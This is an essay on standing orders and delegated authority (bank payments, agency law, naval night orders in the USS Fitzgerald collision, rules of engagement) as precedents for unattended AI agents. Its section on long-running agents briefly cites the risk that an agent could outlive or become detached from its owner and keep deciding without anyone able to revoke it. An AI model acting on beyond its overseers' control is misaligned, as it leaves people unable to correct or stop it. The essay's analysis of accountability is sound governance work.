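# Standing Orders and Delegated Discretion as Precedents for Unattended AI Action

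## Acting on an instruction given in advance

A tenant who pays her rent by standing order instructs her bank once to send a fixed sum to her landlord on the first of every month. The bank sends it each month without asking her again, and she may well be asleep when it does. Britain's Faster Payments system carried 389.4 million standing order payments in 2025, worth £115.7 billion, or £297 each on average, according to Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026).

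In other institutions, too, one person gives permission ahead of time and another acts on it hours or years later, with no one approving the act when it happens. A ship's captain leaves orders for the night watch, a doctor signs an order allowing nurses to give a drug to any patient with certain symptoms, and armies issue rules about when soldiers may open fire. (Parliaments also have "standing orders", but those are rules of procedure.) Lawyers and commanders have had a long time to work out who is responsible when such an act goes wrong. People now give the same kind of instruction to AI systems that work through the night on their own.

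### The terms

The rent payment is an *unattended act*, meaning an act that no person starts or approves at the time it happens. The bank makes it under a *standing authority*, which is permission given in advance for a class of acts and stays in force until it expires or someone withdraws it. The tenant is the *issuer*, the person or body that gives the standing authority. The bank is the *executor*, the person, institution or machine that later acts on it. The *trigger* is the date, event or condition that sets off the act, in this case the first of the month. The *scope* of the authority is the acts, amounts, people and places it covers, so sending the rent to someone other than the landlord would fall outside it. *Discretion* is the judgment left to the executor about whether and how to act, and the bank has almost none here.

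An *escalation rule* sets out when the executor must stop and ask the issuer, such as a bank's promise to ring the tenant before making any payment that would empty her account. An *excluded act* is one that nobody may authorise in advance, so it needs a fresh decision each time. A family might let an accountant pay all its bills but still decide for itself about any sale of the house. *Revocation* is the withdrawal of a standing authority before it would otherwise end, as when the tenant moves out and cancels the order to pay her rent. *Ratification* is approval of an act after the event, which makes the act count as authorised. If the bank sends £50 too much and the tenant, knowing this, says to let it stand, she has ratified the overpayment.

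### What a person on the spot does

Suppose the tenant instead walked to the landlord's office each month with cash. Each payment would be a decision she made that day. She would notice if the building had burnt down or a stranger was sitting behind the desk, and she could keep her money. If she handed it to the wrong man, she would be responsible for the mistake.

A standing order separates these jobs. The tenant decided to pay perhaps three years ago, and the bank now makes each payment. She can still stop one if she knows of a reason to and reaches the bank in time, but nobody is responsible for noticing such a reason unless someone has assigned that job.

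A person can legitimately make a decision in advance. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, compare this to an investor setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. A trade within those limits is fairly her own, even if she is absent when it happens. They argue for a legal registration scheme of their own design, so their concession that rules drafted beforehand do not constrain whatever the drafter forgot carries more weight. An AI system running an online shop could keep to its spending ceiling, deal only with approved partners, and still mislead every customer about prices. Some of what matters will not have occurred to the person when she gives her instructions.

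The case of Pia Farrenkopf, of Pontiac, Michigan, is an extreme instance. She had arranged for her bills to be paid automatically, according to The Express Tribune's *Authorities identify mummified remains of woman in Detroit suburb*; a neighbour cut her grass and her post went to a nearby post office. The Associated Press' *Woman whose mummified body found in Pontiac home remembered* (2015) reports that her account held $87,199.80 in May 2008 and received no deposits afterwards. Her last withdrawal was in February 2009. The payments continued as instructed until the money ran out. The missed mortgage payments led to foreclosure, and in March 2014 workmen sent to repair the house found her body in a car in the garage. The medical examiner could not say when she had died.

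### Neighbouring arrangements

A one-off order ("pay the landlord £900 today") ends once the bank has carried it out, and the person giving it usually knows the circumstances in which it will take effect. A standing order can stay in force after those circumstances have changed, without any notice to the person who gave it.

A standing order permits a class of acts, while general delegation hands over a field of work. UNIDROIT's *Authority of Agents*, part of a set of model rules for international contracts, gives the example of an owner who appoints a manager for an apartment building. The manager may sign short-term leases even though the owner has said nothing about them. Under these rules, authority covers whatever acts its purpose requires, unless the person granting it provides otherwise. The more loosely someone words a standing order, the more it resembles general delegation.

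A fixed automatic rule, such as a thermostat's, differs from a standing authority in another way. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for a digital identity industry body, Bucci and Lu separate capability (what a system is able to do) from authority (what it has a right to do). The distinction doesn't matter for a thermostat, which switches the boiler on when its setting requires and can break down but cannot exceed its permission. An executor under a standing authority can nearly always do more than it is permitted to do. The bank that sends the tenant's £900, for example, is technically able to send her whole balance. The bank's software may be as mechanical as a thermostat, but the bank accepted her instruction and owes her something if it departs from it.

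### Three degrees of discretion

Standing authorities differ most in how much they leave the executor to judge.

Instructions at one end of the range leave no discretion, such as an order to pay a set sum on a set date. UNIDROIT gives the example of a client who tells a bank to buy a thousand shares in a named company at the closing price on a named day. The bank may even supply the shares from its own holdings. This would ordinarily look like a conflict of interest, but the order leaves the bank "no margin for manoeuvre" and so no way to favour itself. If the purchase turns out badly, the fault lies in the instruction, unless the bank bought the wrong thing.

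The next kind is *discretion about stated conditions*, as when a doctor instructs a nurse to give a drug if certain signs are present. The doctor has already decided that the drug suits the illness, so the nurse judges only whether this patient has the signs. A bad outcome can now come from the doctor's instruction or from the nurse's reading of the patient, and somebody has to work out which.

With *discretion about a purpose*, the order is something like "defend the ship", and the executor has to decide both what counts as a threat and how to respond. UNIDROIT gives the example of a shipmaster who has ten days to deliver a cargo. With three days' sailing left, the ship is damaged and has to put in for repairs. He may unload the cargo and send it on by another ship, although the owner never mentioned the possibility. People give orders of this kind because nobody could sensibly list every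 such event in advance.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, which considers how one person might direct many unmanned military vehicles, lists five things a supervisor can hand down: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, and a "policy", meaning a ranking of better and worse outcomes. Real instructions mix them. A subordinate given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome, or report that he cannot. The same duty to report goes with goals, prohibitions and requirements. Supervisors use a policy when they must give orders well ahead for circumstances they cannot foresee. For a policy, Miller lists only a duty to do as well as possible by its standards, which makes sense because one can always do one's best. An executor with wide discretion may therefore never reach a point where it must come back and ask, so an issuer who wants to hear from it has to write a separate escalation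 rule.

How much discretion an executor has also affects whether it may pass the job on. In another UNIDROIT example, a museum asks a London dealer to buy a particular piece of Greek pottery at a German auction, and the dealer may send someone else to bid. If the museum has left the choice of piece to the dealer's expertise, the dealer must do the buying itself.

### The law of agency

Agency law governs what happens when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. These roles correspond roughly to the executor and the issuer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main sections of the Restatement, the standard summary of US courts' rules on agency. Under these rules, both sides must consent to the relationship, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

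An agent has *actual authority* when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act. A standing order that was clear in January therefore supports an act in June only if a reasonable agent would still believe in June that the principal wants it.

According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024), apparent authority depends on an outsider's reasonable belief that the agent is authorised, while actual authority depends on the agent's own reasonable belief, and in both cases the belief must trace back to the principal. UNIDROIT gives the example of a branch manager who hires builders to redecorate without having permission. The company has to honour the contract because branch managers normally can make such contracts and the builders had no reason to doubt this one.

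A principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, with a few exceptions, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. An individual principal's death also ends the authority only once the agent has notice. Under that general rule, a bank that has not heard of a customer's death still has its authority, though banks have rules of their own. Authority also ends, even if nobody tells the agent, when circumstances change so far that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. Of these rules, this comes closest to making someone responsible for noticing a change, but it depends on the agent being in a position to see it.

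Even a proper revocation may not immediately end an agent's power to act. Apparent authority lasts until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe the agent has authority, so a principal may need to tell them as well as the agent. Under UNIDROIT's rules, an agent whose authority has ended may still do what is necessary to protect the principal, such as reselling perishable goods after the principal has died. Bucci and Lu point out that a revocation can arrive while an act is under way, and they want the rules to settle beforehand whether the agent may finish it.

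A principal who ratifies an unauthorized act agrees to be bound by it as if the agent had had authority at the time. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes the doctrine this way in *Ratification* and finds it useful in practice but somewhat uneven in theory. Ratification doesn't require a formal statement. For example, a buyer who knows that his agent overpaid and settles the bill without complaint has ratified the purchase. But the Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. A manager who initials a list of last night's transactions without reading it would have trouble meeting that test.

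Agency law does not apply directly to software. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in law even when it serves as a go-between, and Blycha and colleagues (2026) take the same view of AI agents. The "agent" in "AI agent" is a computer science term. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose treating agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet through engineering, instead of applying its rules to programs unchanged. That seems the right use of it, because actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes and revocation depends on what it has notice of, and it is far from obvious what either would mean for a program.

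### Three meanings of "responsible"

Responsibility for an unattended act can mean any of three things. *Blame* is the judgment that somebody behaved badly. *Legal liability* determines who pays for the loss. The *duty to explain and put right* is the duty to find out what happened, tell the people affected, and repair what can be repaired.

People are often liable for harm they are not to blame for. An employer, for example, has to pay for harm its employee wrongfully does in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes influential but non-binding statements of English law, applied the existing rules to harm from AI. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, nobody can be liable for an AI system's wrongs in the way an employer is for an employee's, because the system is not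 a legal person, but a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) highlights an addition to the final text, that some duties stay with whoever owes them, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital that breaks such a duty through its use of AI is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent, so its insurers might pay for an injury for which no one deserves blame.

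A duty to explain can arise before any court is involved. Sheila Seleoane's body was found in her London flat in February 2022, about two and a half years after she died. According to The Daily Beast's *‘Difficult to Comprehend’ How London Woman Lay Dead for Years Without Discovery*, her landlord, the housing association Peabody, had begun taking the rent from her state benefits after she fell into arrears, and neighbours had complained of a smell as early as October 2019. A year after the discovery, Peabody (2023) apologised, admitted that it had missed opportunities to find her sooner, and described bringing in an outside firm and changing how it worked. Such an explanation requires records that show who authorised what, and on which terms.

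### Long-running agents

An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. A *long-running agent* keeps working, or starts on a schedule or in response to an event, for hours to months without a person present. Its owner has to give it instructions in advance, and the open-source agent OpenClaw has a feature named "standing orders". Most computer systems were not built for this. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains that ordinary access controls are designed for a person who has logged in and is present when a transaction starts, whereas an agent that starts by itself has nobody present to weigh the risks, and its organisation's policies may have changed since it last ran. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent could outlive its owner or become detached from them. *When Intelligence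 Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as acting under delegation only while someone keeps the authority to revoke or override its goals. Without its owner, an agent with discretion in pursuing a purpose could go on making new decisions, whereas Farrenkopf's bank could only go on paying the same bills.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each of the arrangements that follow, from those on a warship's bridge to those for an AI agent's overnight run.

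1. Who gave the instruction, and how long before the act?
2. Who or what carried it out?
3. How much judgment did the executor have: none, judgment about stated conditions, or judgment about a purpose?
4. Who could have stopped the act, and would that person have known in time that it needed stopping?
5. Who answered afterwards, and was it by taking the blame, paying for the loss, or explaining and putting things right?

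## Standing orders on a warship: the USS Fitzgerald collision

A warship under way needs someone in charge at all times, so while the captain sleeps, an *officer of the deck*, often quite junior, runs the ship from the bridge for a few hours at a time. The officer works within the captain's *standing orders*, which the captain signs on taking command. Each evening at sea, the captain adds *night orders*, which can change the standing orders for that night.

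### What the captain keeps and what the officer decides

*Commanding Officer's Standing Orders* (Turner, 2006) draws on interviews with three US Navy captains and with officers who stood watch under such orders. The officer on watch needs the captain's permission before some acts, such as launching a small boat with people in it, but only has to report others afterwards, such as handing over to the next officer. An approaching ship is a special case because nobody on board controls it, but the captain wants to decide how to respond. The officer has to call the captain with a *contact report*, which gives the facts in a set order so that someone in a dark cabin can picture where the other ship is.

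Captains leave the rest to the officer of the deck, and they expect the officer to act without calling when there is no time to call. The officer therefore has discretion over how to keep the ship safe, subject to the captain's escalation rules.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, gives figures from the USS *Fitzgerald*'s standing orders in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020). The officer of the deck had to call the captain about any vessel with a *closest point of approach* of less than 3 nautical miles, meaning the shortest distance that would separate the two ships if both kept their course and speed. The call was due when the other ship was 5 miles away or 20 minutes from its closest point, whichever came first. The officer also had to call if the *Fitzgerald* strayed more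 than a set distance from its planned track. Sailors in the combat information center, an internal room where they monitored radar and cameras, had to work out the course and speed of nearby ships independently so that the bridge could compare their calculations with its own.

Captains choose these limits according to where the ship is sailing. In Seaways' *Captain's Column*, a merchant captain sets different distances for the open sea, the coast and restricted waters, each an absolute minimum. On the container ship *ACX Crystal*, the master (a merchant ship's captain) told his officers to stay at least 1 mile from other vessels and to call him if they could not.

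### The night of 16–17 June 2017

*Fitzgerald* left Yokosuka, Japan, late on the morning of 16 June. The crew loaded ammunition, then ran helicopter and small-boat exercises until about 11 p.m., when the ship turned south for the Philippines. Commander Bryce Benson had been captain for a few weeks. Before leaving the bridge he issued night orders that doubled the distance the ship could stray from its track before anyone had to call him. He told investigators that this let him "get a little more sleep before the next day" and gave the officer of the deck more room to avoid traffic. His second-in-command, the executive officer, went below soon afterwards.

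That left Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock in charge. She had been up since 4 a.m., apart from an hour's nap. The ship was crossing the path of vessels heading to and from Tokyo Bay at about 20 knots, in good visibility.

The table follows the timeline in the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, released in November 2017, and adds a course change that the NTSB took from the ship's log. The Navy identifies six missed calls, at 23:50, 00:00, 00:15, 00:58, 01:08 and 01:25. The other entries come from applying the same rule to the recorded facts. Miles are nautical miles, about 2,000 yards each.

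| Time | What happened | Did the 3-mile rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 23:50 | *Fitzgerald* overtakes a ship within 3 miles | Yes; no call |
| 00:00 | Four ships are nearby, two of them within 3 miles | Yes; no call |
| 00:15 | *Fitzgerald* passes two ships, one within 3 miles | Yes; no call |
| 00:34 | Four ships pass on the left, the closest at 1,500 yards | Yes; Coppock calls Benson |
| 00:58 | Five ships are nearby, and three pass within 3 miles | Yes; no call |
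| 01:08 | *Fitzgerald* crosses one ship's bow at about 650 yards and passes two more at 2 and 2.5 miles | Yes; no call |
| 01:10 | *Crystal* is 11 miles off, ahead and to the right; the watch tries to track it on radar and fails | Yes, by the 20-minute limit, but nobody yet knows how close it will come |
| 01:17 | Coppock calculates that a ship she takes for *Crystal* will pass 1,500 yards away | Yes; no call |
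| 01:22 | Her deputy urges her to slow down and she declines; the ship turns 10 degrees to the right | Yes; no call |
| 01:25 | *Crystal* is 3 miles away, and the watch has calculated a risk of collision with another ship | Yes; no call |
| 01:27 | Coppock orders a right turn, cancels it, and orders a left turn and more speed | Too late for a call to help |
| 01:30 | The ships collide | |

The entry for 01:17 matters most. Coppock may have been tracking the wrong ship, but her own figure of 1,500 yards was far inside the limit, so she had to call Benson. She told investigators that she was comfortable with the distance and planned an "after the fact report". The NTSB describes this as a deliberate breach of the captain's instructions and considers it likely that Benson would have made her act in time if she had called him.

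She still had ways out. *Fitzgerald* had the other ships on its right, so under the international collision rules it had to keep clear of them. A large turn to the right would have taken it safely behind *Crystal*. Coppock rejected that turn because it led towards land, which was more than 8 miles away. Investigators never found out why the ship made its small turn at 01:22. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, it would otherwise have passed about 1,000 yards in front of *Crystal*. (The Navy's earlier report has the ship holding a steady course.)

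*Crystal*'s bow crushed the captain's cabin. It also tore a hole about 13 by 17 feet below the waterline, into a compartment where sailors were sleeping, and seven of them died. The sailors who broke into the cabin found Benson hanging from the side of the ship.

*Crystal*'s master had gone below to rest as well. His second officer watched the destroyer's green light come closer and flashed a signal lamp at it, which the NTSB takes as a sign that he was in doubt. The master had instructed him in the night orders to call if in doubt, but the NTSB doesn't mention a call in its account of those minutes.

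### Why nobody woke the captain

The Navy's timeline has seven occasions for a call between 23:50 and 01:25, about one every 15 minutes. Making them all would have kept Benson awake, and he had just loosened another limit so that he could sleep. Coppock skipped three calls without harm, made one, then skipped two more without harm. Her later failure to call may have been more habit than defiance, though that is a guess about her motives. A 3-mile limit suits the open sea, but in a shipping lane it requires so many calls that an officer is tempted to decide which ones matter, and the captain wrote the rule to keep that decision for himself. People who write escalation rules for AI agents must also choose how often to be interrupted.

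A standing order can also call for notice too late. In February 2025 the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* hit a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt, without injuring anyone. The carrier's captain had gone to his cabin and told the officer of the deck to notify him of any vessel within 1,000 yards, according to Task & Purpose's *USS Harry S Truman collision was nearly 'catastrophic,' investigation finds*. The carrier was moving at 19 knots, fast enough to cover 1,000 yards in about a minute and a half. When the captain reached the bridge, the other ship was 500 yards away, and he reversed the officer's last helm order.

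Benson's orders also required the ship to broadcast its identity and position automatically in areas of high traffic density, but neither he nor the Navy had defined "high". *Fitzgerald* did not broadcast this information that night, in waters that an official sailing guide says are known for heavy traffic and frequent collisions.

Others besides Coppock could have raised the alarm. Lieutenant Natalie Combs, the tactical action officer, ran the combat information center, where her team was also responsible for tracking nearby ships. One radar display there was full of clutter, and the sailors using it neither reported the problem nor switched to the other radar. The sailor on the night camera kept falling asleep, so his supervisor made him stand up. Combs's team and the bridge team hardly spoke. The U.S. Navy also found that the lookouts were watching only the left side of the ship, although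 the danger was on the right.

The executive officer told NTSB investigators that he did not trust Coppock. He had never told Benson, the captain, partly because he trusted Benson's judgment of her more than his own. Had he done so, the night might have gone differently. He also did not offer to stay up, because he was tired and already thinking about the next morning's drills. The standing orders had no rule about reporting doubts about another officer.

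### Who answered for it

Coppock pleaded guilty in May 2018 to dereliction of duty contributing to the deaths of the seven sailors. The U.S. Navy's published court results list her sentence as a reprimand and the loss of two-thirds of her pay for three months; CBS News' *USS Fitzgerald officer pleads guilty in deadly collision* (2018) gives the loss as half her pay. She was accused of failing to follow the captain's standing orders, according to Fox News' *USS Fitzgerald officer pleads guilty in collision that killed 7 sailors*. "There is nothing I can do now but take responsibility," she told the court, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald Officer of the Deck Pleads Guilty* (2018).

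Benson and Combs never stood trial. According to USNI News (2018), the Navy decided in June 2018 not to prosecute them for negligent homicide but kept the lesser charges of negligent dereliction of duty resulting in death and improper hazarding of a vessel. It dropped every criminal charge against Lieutenant Irian Woodley, who had been on duty with Combs, and sent his case to a board of inquiry that was likely to end his career.

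The Navy dropped those charges too in April 2019. The Navy Secretary instead censured both officers in writing, according to the U.S. Navy's *SECNAV Issues Letters of Censure to Fitzgerald Officers* (2019). Both had already lost their posts and received nonjudicial punishment, which is discipline without a trial (The Japan Times, 2019). The Navy gave the public no explanation, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy dropping charges against USS Fitzgerald's former CO and tactical action officer*. The dead sailors' families received a message citing unspecified "legal reasons", quoted in Navy Times' *In the aftermath of the Fitzgerald collision* (2019). So no court decided whether the captain, who was in his cabin during the collision, had been criminally negligent.

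All four officers charged had been on board. Ashore, Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, asked to retire several months early. His reasons were not yet public when The Maritime Executive's *Rowden* (2017) appeared. Shortly after news of his retirement became public, he announced common standing orders for the whole surface fleet. Repairs to the destroyer cost more than $300 million, and *Crystal*'s owners agreed to pay the Navy about $27 million.

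### Is a captain accountable while asleep?

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a US Navy captain who delegates authority remains responsible for the safety of the entire command. Turner gives a nearly identical example, in which a captain is away from the bridge during a collision and is still responsible for it. The officer of the deck who failed to call the captain shares that responsibility but does not relieve the captain of it. This rule is stricter than the law on commanders whose troops commit war crimes, which depends on what the commander knew or should have known.

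The main argument for the rule is that a captain makes the important decisions while awake. He chooses who stands watch, trains them and sets the distances at which they must call him. If being asleep were an excuse, a captain could reduce his blame by knowing less. A strict rule gives him a reason to find out how his officers behave when he is not there.

Benson's own record supports this. The ship had a near-collision in the month he took command, and the U.S. Navy found that the ship's leaders made no effort to learn the causes. He held no briefing on the route south, although it crossed busy shipping lanes. The NTSB concluded that he should have put a more experienced officer on the bridge, and several were available. Coppock also told him in her one call, nearly an hour before the collision, that she was taking the ship within a mile of other vessels.

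In Benson's defense, he had asked to be told about every ship that would pass within 3 miles, and his officer decided not to tell him. She held the Navy's qualification for the job, and his deputy had doubts but did not share them with him. The crew was inexperienced because the ship had spent most of 2016 in a shipyard, but Benson knew this and had revised the watch list several times to put senior people in the key positions. It is even harder to argue that he committed a crime than to say what he could have done from his cabin to avoid the collision.

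The rule can also draw attention away from the people above the captain. The NTSB found that the Navy had failed to oversee the ship's schedule, training and rest. The squadron's staff ashore had helped plan the exhausting day before the collision. The Navy had long had rest rules for aircrew. In 2013 it recommended better watch schedules to its ships, but it did not require them until after the 2017 accidents. *Crystal*'s second officer, whose employer had to follow international rest rules, had had 12.5 hours off in the previous 24. Absent captains were also not the whole problem, since the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was on the bridge when it collided with a tanker two months after *Fitzgerald*, killing ten sailors.

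The U.S. Navy called a captain's responsibility "absolute" and also said that no single person bore full responsibility for the collision, and both statements can be true. A captain can fairly lose his command and have to explain what went wrong without anyone proving what he knew, because the next crew's safety depends on that accountability. Criminal blame for seven deaths needs stronger grounds and should rest on what he did or neglected before he went to bed. Benson had done or neglected enough by then for a court to consider. Neither penalty applies to the people who set the schedule, so someone has to examine their decisions separately.

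The *Truman* collision suggests how easily that examination can fall short. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) confirms that the Navy removed the captain. The investigators wrote that he had "abdicated his responsibility" to his navigator and the officer of the deck, according to Military Times' *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors*. But sailors on deck watch told investigators they were sleeping two to four hours a day. They were standing watch 84 hours a week, while the Navy's staffing model is based on 56. Nearly eight years after *Fitzgerald*, the investigators had to recommend that the command in charge of carriers write its own policy on crew rest.

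## Rules of engagement: deciding to fire without asking

On the *Fitzgerald*, Coppock had about ten minutes to call her captain. A crew facing an attack from the air may have one or two minutes, and the people who decide whether a country goes to war may be thousands of miles away. Armed forces therefore make much of the decision beforehand in *rules of engagement*, orders that set out when their members may start or continue to fight, and within what limits. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the US Army's 2020 handbook for military lawyers, explains that the rules are meant to keep commanders acting on national policy, particularly when they cannot reach anyone above them.

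The United States has permanent rules of engagement for operations abroad, the *Standing Rules of Engagement*. The Secretary of Defense approves them, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issues them. The text dates from June 2005 and stays in effect until someone rescinds it. The Department of Defense (2023) released it with the secret parts removed. *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (Corn, 2016) mentions a revision that Corn had worked on as an Army lawyer, but the Army's handbook still treated the 2005 version as current in 2020. That version appears to be in force today, so a sailor who fires a missile this year may be acting on permission given in 2005.

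### What counts as hostile

Under the rules, the commander of a unit, such as a platoon, ship or aircraft, always has "the inherent right and obligation" to defend it against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Because defense is also an obligation, a captain who holds fire can be as much at fault as one who fires. Senior officers can restrict the force a commander uses to carry out a mission, but not the commander's right to defend the unit. A commander can also limit how individual members defend themselves, for example by forbidding a sentry to shoot until the platoon leader gives the word.

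A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has chosen to protect. It includes force used directly to stop American troops doing their job. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Service members of any rank may decide that force is imminent, based on all the facts known to US forces at the time. In the text, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

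This resembles the doctor's instruction to give a drug if certain signs are present, except that a sailor has to work out what a stranger in another aircraft is about to do, which is harder than reading a temperature off a thermometer. The Department of Defense text gives examples of threatening behaviour, most of them still secret, and warns commanders that no list will define hostile intent in every case. In practice, the executor has something close to discretion over how to achieve a set purpose, keeping the unit alive.

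Trumbull's *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* uses two invented cases to show the limits of self-defense. In the first, a mob throws petrol bombs at the guards of a foreign air base, and the guards may clearly use force. In the second, Spartan troops are helping Macedonia under a treaty that requires them to clear every operation with the Macedonians, except in self-defense. The Spartans learn that the men who organised earlier attacks on them are meeting in a warehouse, and there is no time to consult. Trumbull thinks they probably could not bomb the warehouse in self-defense, because nothing suggests that the men are about to attack, and past attacks and a shortage of time are not enough to make a threat imminent.

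Even when a threat is imminent, the commander should warn the other side and give it a chance to stop if time and circumstances allow, but does not have to. The response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope may not exceed what the defense requires. Before firing on an aircraft, the commander must also consider that it may be civilian, lost, in distress or hijacked, or that its pilot may be trying to defect.

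Soldiers can sometimes arrange to learn more before they have to decide whether to fire. At a well-planned checkpoint, signs, barriers and loudspeakers slow an approaching car, and soldiers can follow up with lasers or warning shots. Whether the driver stops or speeds up helps soldiers judge the threat. *Rules of Engagement* recommends these measures partly for that reason, but points out that they are much harder to arrange for a convoy or a foot patrol.

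### Firing on someone for what they are

None of this applies once a senior authority has *declared a force hostile*. Troops may then attack its members without waiting for a hostile act or sign of hostile intent, unless those members are surrendering or are unable to fight because of wounds or sickness. Lawyers describe this as a shift from *conduct* to *status*, because the decision to fire now depends on whether a person belongs to the hostile force rather than on what he is doing.

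That is a narrower question, though not always an easy one. A declaration also moves much of the responsibility upwards, because whoever made it has decided that these people are targets, and the soldier answers for identifying them correctly. Only certain officials may make such a declaration, and the part of the rules that names them is secret.

### Adjusting the rules for a mission

Standing rules that apply everywhere cannot suit every operation, so commanders adjust them with *supplemental measures*, which they pick from a numbered list. The starting point is permissive. A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless the rules reserve it to someone more senior or a superior has restricted it. (A companion set of rules for most duties inside the United States works the other way round: a weapon or tactic that the rules do not approve needs the Secretary's permission.)

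The President or the Secretary of Defense must approve some measures, and the *combatant commanders*, the senior officers who each run operations in a region or a field such as space, must approve others. Most measures at these levels permit something otherwise off limits. In one sample message in the Department of Defense text, a task force commander worried about crime around his base asks his superior for authority to use riot control agents such as pepper spray.

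Lower commanders may tighten the rules of engagement they are given but not loosen them. In an example from the Army's handbook, a task force receives rules that place no limit on unobserved indirect fire, which means shelling a target that nobody on the firing side can see. Its commander wants his troops to use less of it and may order this on his own authority, but he must notify the Secretary of Defense, who approved the original rules. Superiors need to know about such changes because a unit with tighter rules may be unable to do something they are counting on.

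Commanders also have to withdraw measures that no longer fit. Another pair of sample messages deals with a border conflict between two imaginary countries, Purple and Yellow. The first message orders American ships to stay 50 nautical miles from both coasts. Once the fighting dies down, the second lifts that limit and orders the ships to watch the forces of a third country, Orange, by all means short of armed force. Each message has a serial number so that units can tell which is the latest.

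Ordinary soldiers usually get the rules on a pocket card, and those with an old card may believe they still have authority that has been revoked. *Rules of Engagement* suggests dating each card, or issuing new cards in a different colour and destroying the old ones. It also stresses that nobody can consult a card in the middle of a crisis, so soldiers have to learn the rules beforehand. Ideally they do this in exercises where actors begin peacefully, become agitated and perhaps start shooting.

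### Who answers for what

Commanders are responsible for the rules of engagement they issue, even when lawyers draft them. Those rules must comply with the law and with the rules of more senior commanders. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law, which trains officers in the law of war, emphasises that rules of engagement often restrict force further than the law does but may never permit force that the law forbids.

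The person who fires is responsible for interpreting the facts known at the time reasonably. Facts that investigators discover later do not make a reasonable decision wrongful. The Debrief reported that the Pentagon's updated *Law of War Manual* similarly allows action in fast-moving combat based on "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time". Good faith alone is a weaker test than reasonableness, because a frightened or careless person can sincerely hold an unreasonable belief.

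Soldiers can also lose the right to claim self-defense. First Lieutenant Michael Behenna had orders to take an Iraqi detainee home and release him. Instead he drove the man into the desert, stripped him and interrogated him at gunpoint without authorisation, threatening to kill him. Behenna testified that he shot the man in self-defense after the man threw a piece of concrete and lunged for the gun. A court-martial sentenced him to 25 years in 2009, and a senior officer cut the sentence to 20. The military's highest court upheld the conviction because Behenna had created the danger through his own unlawful assault. According to Corn, 37 retired generals and admirals objected that no one in a combat zone should forfeit self-defense merely because his conduct was unauthorised. Their point about the dangers of combat is fair in general, but it applies poorly to this case because Behenna had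 orders to release the prisoner.

Soldiers have a duty to refuse a *manifestly unlawful* order, such as one to shoot prisoners, and the order does not protect them if they obey. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows obedience as a defence to a war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under American military law, the test is whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the order was unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley claimed that he had orders to kill the villagers of My Lai, in Vietnam, but the courts convicted him of murder. Unlike an excluded act, a manifestly unlawful act cannot be authorised by anyone, even at the time, so the executor must be able to recognise it without help.

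Commanders can also be criminally responsible for what their troops do without orders. For a military commander, Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out these elements:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
2. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly.
3. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to.
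4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps within his or her power to prevent or stop it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

The United States has not joined the court, but the list is a useful statement of what *command responsibility* involves. It is narrower than the naval rule that holds a captain accountable even while asleep. Under it, whoever issues the rules also has duties afterward. A general who hears that his troops are killing people without justification cannot defend himself just by saying that the rules he gave them were lawful.

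### The *Stark* and the *Vincennes*

In two Persian Gulf incidents fourteen months apart, one captain was at fault for failing to fire, and another fired at the wrong aircraft.

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, which was on patrol, and killed 37 sailors. The pilot apparently mistook the frigate for a merchant ship bound for an Iranian port. Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, and American crews were used to seeing its aircraft fly over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran. The *Stark*'s crew knew about this jet and radioed it to identify itself, but they never fired. The captain, Glenn Brindel, was not in the combat information center when the missiles hit.

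Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that the existing rules were enough for the *Stark* to warn the jet and, in words Corn quotes, "to defend herself against hostile intent without absorbing the first hit". On this view, Brindel already had the permission he needed. Sharp blamed him for letting the ship's readiness decline until his watch could not act on that permission. The Navy removed Brindel from command, reprimanded him and let him retire. It also reprimanded the tactical action officer, who resigned.

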